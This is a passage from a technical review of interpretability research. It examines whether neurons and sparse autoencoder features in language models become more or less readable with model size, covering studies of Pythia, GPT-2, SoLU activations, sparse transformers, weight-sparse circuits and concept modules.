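By this measure, monosemanticity has no consistent relationship with model size. Pythia-410M appears more monosemantic than Pythia-6.9B, which fits Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, but Pythia-1B appears less monosemantic than Pythia-1.4B. GPT-2 models with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters appear more monosemantic than the one with 355 million, while GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion, appears less monosemantic than all three. Yan and colleagues add that differences in training data and methods may make such comparisons unreliable. This is less of a concern for the Pythia models, which were trained on the same data. However, Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B have layers of the same width and differ in depth, so comparing them does not test whether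 wider layers reduce crowding.

Yan and colleagues then looked for changes within individual models trained with direct preference optimization, a method that makes a model more likely to give the answers people prefer. In three GPT-2 models, this training raised their measure in the early layers but lowered it in later ones. Llama models have no bias terms, so for these they measured how much a layer's activations differ between inputs, using one minus the cosine similarity. This difference also rose with preference training. Adding a training term that rewards such differences increased the share of answers that GPT-3.5 judged acceptable in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. For Llama-2-7B, the share of acceptable answers to toxic prompts rose from 44 to 56 per cent.

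The second measure can't show that single neurons became more monosemantic. Rotating a layer's axes leaves the cosine similarity between any two inputs' activations unchanged, but it can turn neurons that each respond to one concept into neurons that respond to a mixture of concepts, as it did in AlexNet. The experiment shows only that more varied activations helped preference training.

Neither side asked people or a language model to interpret the neurons, and the measures can give different results for the same neuron. Yan and colleagues have the stronger argument about the effect of size, because the evidence does not show that the number of monosemantic neurons falls steadily as models grow, though it does not show that the number stays constant either. It is still unclear whether monosemanticity helps a model perform.

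### Neurons and SAE features in the same models

If superposition hides readable concepts, SAE features should be easier to interpret than neurons in language models, as they were in vision. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found that learned features had higher explanation scores than the alternatives they tested. The advantage held even when the dictionary had fewer features than the layer had dimensions, so it can't come only from a large dictionary with many narrow features. The researchers also checked scores on random text, where features are at some disadvantage because they are active less often, and concluded that the advantage did not depend on top-activating excerpts.

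Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, compared neurons and SAE features in Gemma-2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They gave the models simple factual statements and selected the units that responded strongly. GPT-4o-mini then predicted each unit's activations, following the method of Bills and colleagues. Features scored about 0.6, roughly four times the score for neurons. When the researchers ranked units by activation and scored them one at a time, the top features scored about 0.7 and the top neurons less than 0.4.

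In another test, Chen and colleagues chose facts about five relations and varied their share of the input from 0 to 100 per cent. Features linked to these facts were almost inactive when the share was zero and became more active as it rose. Neurons linked to the same facts were active even when none of the facts appeared, and their activity changed much less as the share rose.

The size of the gap applies only to units active on factual statements, and a random sample of neurons and features could give a different ratio. Chen and colleagues also report that removing one feature can lower the probability of the right answer by about 60 per cent, three times the effect of removing one neuron. However, to remove a feature they replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, and the reconstruction error may account for part of the drop.

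Many features can be uninterpretable even when strongly active ones score highly. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), whose title refers to the length of activation vectors, not model size, trains several kinds of SAE on Qwen3-8B. In its test, a language model describes a feature and then uses the description to predict where the feature is active. Only 19 to 21 per cent of features count as interpretable, with no significant difference between the kinds of SAE. This pass rate is not directly comparable with a correlation of 0.6.

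### Do larger models have more readable features?

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. They found that measures of feature quality, including how well explanations fit the features, generally improved as the SAE grew. Because this result concerns the size of the SAE, it doesn't show whether GPT-4's features are easier or harder to interpret than those of a smaller model.

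Heap and colleagues scored SAE features with one method across Pythia models of different sizes, but the scores also rose with size in random networks, and the dictionaries grew along with the models. Chen and colleagues' study of two Gemma models and the various studies of larger models compared units or kinds of SAE, not model sizes. None of the studies discussed here separates the effect of the subject model's size from that of the dictionary's size.

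Any choice of dictionary size biases a comparison between models of different sizes. If every model gets 65,000 features, a larger model that represents more concepts may have to fit several into one feature, which will make its features look less interpretable. If the dictionary grows with the layer, its narrower features will make the larger model look more interpretable. A fair test would train dictionaries of several sizes on each model, compare the models' scores across all those sizes, and repeat the process on networks with random weights.

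### Features that are still mixed or duplicated

An average over features can also hide problems in the most important ones. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested more than 600 SAEs, mainly on models with 70 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They ranked each SAE's features by *dominance*, a feature's average share of the SAE's total activation. The ten most frequently active features account for a median of 7.8 per cent of the activation on each input, though the dictionaries contain thousands of features.

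Zhang and Wang scored each feature by having a language model read its explanation and rank three excerpts, taken from the lower part, middle and top of the feature's range, by how strongly they activate the feature. This tests more than whether the feature is on or off, and random guessing gives the right order one time in six. The most dominant quarter of features averaged 61.8 per cent, compared with 64.1 per cent for the rest. The difference is statistically reliable but small, and it reversed slightly in two of the seven kinds of SAE.

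A lower score could mean that dominant features respond to several concepts, or only that they are harder to describe. Zhang and Wang therefore also trained 210 SAEs on artificial data with known concepts, where no language model was needed. Dominant features were again slightly less likely to respond to only one concept, which supports their claim that some of the difference comes from polysemanticity.

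The SAEs also contained near-duplicate features. Each SAE feature has one set of weights that determines when it is active and a direction it adds to the reconstruction. Two features can be active at different times but add nearly the same direction. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". One is active at 316 positions and the other at 57, but they are active together at only 7. Yet adding either direction to the model's activations usually made the word "aim" more likely in prompts such as "The campaign's central". A person could describe both features well from their top excerpts without noticing that they have much the same effect. In the median SAE, the most dominant quarter of features had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates per feature as the average.

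These problems do not clearly get worse as the subject model gets larger. In Zhang and Wang's tests of larger models, dominant features scored lower than the rest in 42 per cent of SAEs for Qwen3-8B, 50 per cent for Qwen3-14B and 42 per cent for Qwen3-32B. If dominance made no difference, the figure would be about 50 per cent. It was 75 per cent for Gemma-2-9B, so the model family or the kind of SAE may matter more than size. These percentages only compare dominant features with the rest, so they do not measure how readable a model's features are overall.

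### Small circuits made of neurons

SAE features are easier to describe than neurons, but they may not be necessary for tracing how a model produces an answer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for *circuits*, small sets of units that account for a model's behavior on a task. In one task, Llama 3.1 8B has to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". To test a circuit, the researchers replaced the activation of every unit outside it with that unit's average and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. They also removed the circuit, which should destroy the preference.

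About 200 neurons were enough to pass both tests almost perfectly, and circuits of SAE features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the output of the whole fully connected block, where entries have no special status. Using the actual neurons, just after the nonlinear function, made circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap with SAE features.

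In a second example, the instruction-tuned version of the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found 257 neurons, and the researchers selected by hand 23 that had especially meaningful descriptions from Choi and colleagues' automated explainer. These 23 neurons formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, changing the activation of a single neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

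This is strong evidence that some neurons in an 8-billion-parameter model have understandable roles, but weaker evidence about the average neuron. A neuron that responds to retail, chess and volcanoes can still belong to a small circuit for a question about shops, which involves only one of those concepts, but a description of the neuron over all text would have to include all three. The 23 neurons in the Texas example are only 9 per cent of the circuit, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that complete circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

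### Excellent neurons and a low average

Both results can hold in the same model, such as GPT-2 XL. Even if its roughly 1,700 neurons with explanation scores of at least 0.8 averaged 0.9, they would add only 0.005 to the average score across all 307,200 neurons. Sparse probing is designed to find neurons from this small group. One neuron for each of 100 concepts would make up 0.02 per cent of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B.

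This uneven distribution resembles the one in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, where the neurons for important concepts tended to be monosemantic. Whether a passage is in French affects the prediction of nearly every word in it, so confusing French with something else would make many predictions worse. "Social security" matters only in a few places and never occurs at the same position as another compound word, so it can share neurons with little effect on predictions. Language contains far more concepts like "social security" than like French.

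The number of easily read neurons can therefore grow with model size while their share falls. In a hypothetical case where 1 per cent of neurons in the smallest Pythia model and 0.1 per cent in the largest were easy to read, the smallest would have 123 such neurons and the largest 524. A researcher looking for concept neurons would have more than four times as many to find in the largest model, but one scoring a random sample of the same size from each model would find a tenth as many readable neurons in the largest. Better concept neurons and lower average scores need not conflict.

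The two approaches can also disagree about a single neuron. One compound-word neuron in the smallest Pythia model responds to a wide variety of phrases, but 16 of its 20 strongest activations in a search of 10 billion words and word pieces came from German words beginning with "Schönhe". An explainer given only those excerpts could write a narrow explanation that scored well on similar text, so the neuron would count as readable in one test and polysemantic in the other.

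## Training experiments that change how readable neurons are

Researchers can separate size from other causes of a trend by training networks that differ in only one respect. For example, adversarial training improved the feature visualizations of a ResNet-50 without changing its size. Experiments with language models have changed the activation function, the number of neurons that can be active, the number of nonzero weights and the step before the output. These language models have about 2 million to 50 billion parameters, and even the largest is small by 2026 standards.

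### An activation function that favors single neurons

Before their work on toy models, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to train language models with less superposition. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron applies its nonlinear function to its own input, whatever the other neurons' inputs are. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

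SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + … + exp(xₙ))

| Inputs to four neurons | Activations after SoLU |
|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.8, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

A concept that uses one neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a concept spread evenly over four loses three quarters of its strength. During training, this favors giving a concept its own neuron.

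SoLU on its own made models perform like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Superposition theory predicts this if sharing neurons is useful. The researchers removed the loss by adding layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard average and spread. With it, SoLU models performed like ordinary models of 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

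Three of the researchers then judged 60 random neurons from each of ten models, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading about 20 passages with its activations highlighted. They marked a neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations.

| Size of model | Interpretable neurons, ordinary model | Interpretable neurons, SoLU model |
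|---|---|---|
| 1, 16, 24 and 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers (50 billion parameters) | 33% | 42% |

In the ordinary models, the share of interpretable neurons hardly changed between 1 and 64 layers, whereas explanation scores fell as GPT-2 models grew. These results are compatible because finding a theme in a neuron's strongest activations is an easier test than explanation scoring. With 60 neurons per model, each share has a standard error of about 6 points, so this comparison could easily miss a change of 10 points.

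It is less clear whether SoLU stops working in large models. The gain of 9 points at 64 layers has a standard error of about 9, and it differs from the earlier gain of 25 points by only about 1.6 standard errors. The fall in the SoLU models' share of readable neurons, from about 60 to 42 per cent, is harder to attribute to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which people can't identify in two minutes. But if so, the share should also have fallen in the ordinary 64-layer model, and it did not.

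They also saw some neurons split as models grew. For example, a small model had one neuron for hexadecimal numbers, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular hexadecimal characters. Gurnee and colleagues later suggested that some neurons also split in the Pythia models.

### Concepts hidden in small activations

The layer normalization that restored performance may also have restored superposition. Suppose a concept adds 1 to each of the first two neurons in a layer of four. SoLU shrinks the pattern (1, 1, 0, 0) to (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). Normalization then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives (1, 1, −1, −1). SoLU shrinks a pattern four times as strong, (4, 4, 0, 0), to (2, 2, 0, 0), and normalization turns that into (1, 1, −1, −1) as well.

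The rest of the network therefore receives the weak pattern at full strength. Researchers who look at the activations before normalization, as the evaluators did, see only small values that are easy to dismiss.

One researcher checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. Among about a thousand examples, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after normalization than before. The check was informal and not blinded, but the result fits the researchers' warning that SoLU may make some concepts easier to read by hiding others.

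Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about their test, because a neuron's strongest activations are a poor guide to its weaker ones, particularly when the model's design favors clean strong activations. The note points to *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which examined SAE features over their full range of activations.

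Bills and colleagues also tried sparse activation functions, which leave fewer of a layer's neurons active. OpenAI reports that changing the activation function raised explanation scores. Some of the gain may come from the scoring method. Chen showed that an explanation's score can rise just because it identifies the excerpts in which a neuron is active, and a sparse function probably concentrates a neuron's activity in fewer excerpts.

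### Separating width from sparsity

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) varied layer width separately from the number of active neurons. They trained five-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Each fully connected layer has 256 × *M* neurons, where *M* is the width multiplier. A top-k rule keeps the *K* largest activations for each token and sets the others to zero. If *K* is 2, activations of 0.3, 2.1, 0, 1.4 and 0.9 become 0, 2.1, 0, 1.4 and 0.

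Unlike SoLU, this rule leaves no small activations for a later step to enlarge. At each of seven widths, the researchers trained one model for each of four values of *K* and a dense model with no limit, for a total of 35 models. All 35 used the same data in the same order and started from the same random seed.

The researchers scored each neuron with a version of the detection test. GPT-4o-mini classified 20 new examples, half of which activated the neuron. The table gives the average accuracy on 100 random neurons per model.

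| Model | Neurons per layer | Active neurons per token | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | at most 8 | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | no limit | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | no limit | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Dense, narrow | 256 | no limit | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| Guessing | | | 0.5 | |

The three dense models differ only in width. Making the layers 32 times as wide raised the score by 0.10, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.18. Width probably helps, as superposition theory predicts when the data stay fixed. This comparison is better evidence than the correlation between relative width and readability in vision models, which came from different layers of the same network. But the gain is only about 0.02 per doubling, and children's stories contain far fewer concepts than ordinary text,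 so extra neurons may reduce superposition more easily here than in a general language model.

Sparsity had a larger effect than width. At equal width, the top-k rule raised the score by 0.20, about twice the gain from making a dense model 32 times as wide. The sparse model also scored 0.26 higher than the dense model of equal loss. The top-k rule accounts for 0.20 of that difference, and the other 0.06 is the gap between the dense models of equal width and equal loss. Korznikov and colleagues report a 43 per cent improvement over the dense model of equal loss. The relative improvement is much larger when measured from the chance level of 0.5, because the sparse model scored 0.366 above chance and the dense model 0.105.

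These figures don't show what sparsity would do in a narrow layer. With 8 active neurons out of 8,192, the average neuron is active on at most 0.1 per cent of tokens, so it can specialize in something rare. With 8 out of 256, the average could be as high as 3 per cent, and each neuron would have to cover much more of the text. Much of the top-k rule's benefit may therefore depend on width, and scoring the narrow sparse models would test this.

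Each model was trained only once, so the confidence intervals reflect the choice of neurons but not the variation between training runs. The test may also give higher scores to rarely active neurons, because examples that clearly activate a neuron are easier to separate from examples that do not. Heap and colleagues found high scores on a similar test even in networks with random weights, so an untrained sparse model would be a useful control. In a separate check, the researchers looked at 20 randomly chosen neurons across a range of activation strengths and found a specific concept for each, such as verbs of planning, loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

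Sparsity has a cost in prediction, which the researchers summarize with a formula fitted to all 35 models:

loss = 1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

According to the formula, lowering *K* from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 per cent, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide offsets the increase. However, the sparse model needed 8,192 neurons per layer to match a dense model with 1,024. Very wide, sparse layers also leave some neurons unused. With 16,384 neurons and *K* = 8, 23 per cent were practically never active.

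The scored models have only about 2 million to 22 million parameters, not counting word embeddings. Korznikov and colleagues see the formula as a path toward larger interpretable models, but nobody has shown that it holds at a larger scale or on ordinary text.

### Compressing a readable layer

The researchers also used the sparse model to study how polysemantic neurons can arise. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of one of the model's 8,192-neuron layers from the same inputs. The dense layer was fairly accurate, but its neurons were polysemantic. One combined the unrelated roles of four neurons in the sparse layer, which were promoting body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon".

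Korznikov and colleagues estimate that each dense neuron mixes about 150 sparse ones. That number is probably too high, because it depends on which sparse neurons are active at the same time as the dense one. Up to eight sparse neurons are active on each token, so a dense neuron that copied only one of them would still appear to involve the others. The weights are more direct evidence of mixing. A dense neuron's weights resembled a weighted average of the weights of the sparse neurons matched to it, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the matches.

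Two layers can do nearly the same job even if only one has readable neurons. Compression alone was enough to mix the concepts, which supports the superposition account. However, the dense layer learned by copying a sparse one, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces polysemantic neurons in the same way.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the connections between neurons. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily use a concept spread over many other neurons. The researchers also allowed only a quarter of the activations to be nonzero, a much milder limit than in the Sparse Transformer.

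They measured interpretability by the size of the circuits that the model needs for 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a pruning procedure freezes as many neurons and other components as possible at their average activation while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 86 per cent for the right answer. The score is the average number of connections left per task, and a lower score counts as more interpretable.

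Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on ordinary code. At a fixed model size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Widening the model with the number of layers fixed improved this trade-off, so a larger model could have smaller circuits at the same capability. When Gao and colleagues kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, wider models were more capable and had smaller circuits.

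The larger models in that last comparison have more neurons but the same number of working connections, so each neuron has fewer of them. The result shows the benefit of spreading a fixed number of connections over more neurons, which differs from the usual way of scaling a dense model. Unlike extra width, more training data generally made the models' circuits larger, although it lowered their loss. This fits the prediction that more data at a fixed width increases crowding, but circuit size is not a direct measure of superposition.

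Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The researchers found it hard to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Some neurons remained polysemantic, especially in circuits for more complex tasks.

A small circuit can still contain neurons that nobody understands, as Arora and colleagues' circuits in Llama showed. Gao and colleagues therefore examined three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. One circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.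 The successful prediction is good evidence that the researchers understood the circuit, but they had chosen the three tasks because the circuits looked simple.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights without choosing a task first. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. A rule is good if restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovers at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25 per cent.

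| Model | Weights that pass on the text used to write the rule | Weights that pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The two story models are the cleanest comparison because they have the same architecture. On the text used to write the rules, the sparse model's rate was less than twice the dense model's, but on new text it was more than six times as high. Some of this gap may arise because removing one weight from a dense model usually changes its predictions very little, so noise can make even a correct rule fail. Still, as with neurons, limiting what the network can use made its individual parts easier to describe.

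### Concepts built in by design

Researchers at Guide Labs kept an ordinary transformer and added an interpretable step before its output. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call this step a concept module. It rewrites the vector from the transformer's last layer as a sum:

last-layer vector = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The known part uses about 33,000 named concepts, each with its own direction. An automatic system labels the training text with these concepts, and the module learns to detect them. The unknown part has three times as many unlabelled directions to capture what the named concepts miss. The residual is whatever remains. Because the model's output depends only on the sum of these three parts, researchers can calculate exactly how much each concept raises or lowers the score of a possible next word.

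Madsen and colleagues trained models of many sizes across three orders of magnitude of compute. Some predict the next token, and others are diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens. Four measures of the module improved as compute increased in both kinds of model. The researchers used the trend in the smaller diffusion models to predict the results for Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters.

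| Measure | Better when | Predicted for 8B | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in detecting the labelled concepts | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between the known and unknown parts | lower | 2.16 | 1.55 |
| Share of the output that comes from known and unknown concepts | higher | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Match between a concept's name and the words it promotes (1 to 5) | higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

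Concept detection and the separation of the known and unknown parts improved mainly with the number of parameters, while the match between names and words improved mainly with the amount of training text. Separation did not improve steadily during the 8-billion-parameter run. The overlap between the two parts rose sharply in the final third of main training, to about 2.7, which the researchers attribute to heavier masking and the model's growing reliance on its own concept predictions instead of the correct labels. The value of 1.55 was measured after a further, shorter phase of training.

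With the module, Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. This is good evidence that a language model can contain a large set of named concepts without a growing loss of capability.

The four measures cannot show that ordinary neurons become more readable with scale, because they all start from the last layer's vector and none depends on how the earlier neurons produced it. If the earlier layers were replaced with others that gave the same vector, every measure would stay the same, even if the new neurons were much more polysemantic. Such a replacement is realistic, since the compressed layer in the Sparse Transformer study produced nearly the same output as the original even though its neurons were far more polysemantic.

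The researchers trained the model to detect the labelled concepts and to keep the unknown part separate from the known part, and two of the measures also test these goals. A larger model may do better on them simply because it learns its training tasks better.

The share of the output that comes from concepts includes both named and unknown concepts. A model would score 0.9 if named concepts supplied 10 per cent of its output, unknown concepts 80 per cent and the residual 10 per cent, even though a reader could name very little of what drove the prediction.

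The match between names and words is closer to a test of readability, and no training objective rewards it directly. But it covers only directions that already have names. Madsen and colleagues write that the module avoids superposition because each concept has its own direction. But the module has more than 100,000 known and unknown directions in a vector of about 4,000 numbers, so many directions must overlap. A larger model has a longer vector and so more room to separate the same list of concepts, whereas an ordinary network may use the extra room to represent more concepts.

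A direct test would apply the same explanation score to randomly chosen neurons in the earlier layers of these models, at each size, with and without the concept module. This would show whether training a model to use named concepts at the output also makes the neurons in earlier layers easier to read.
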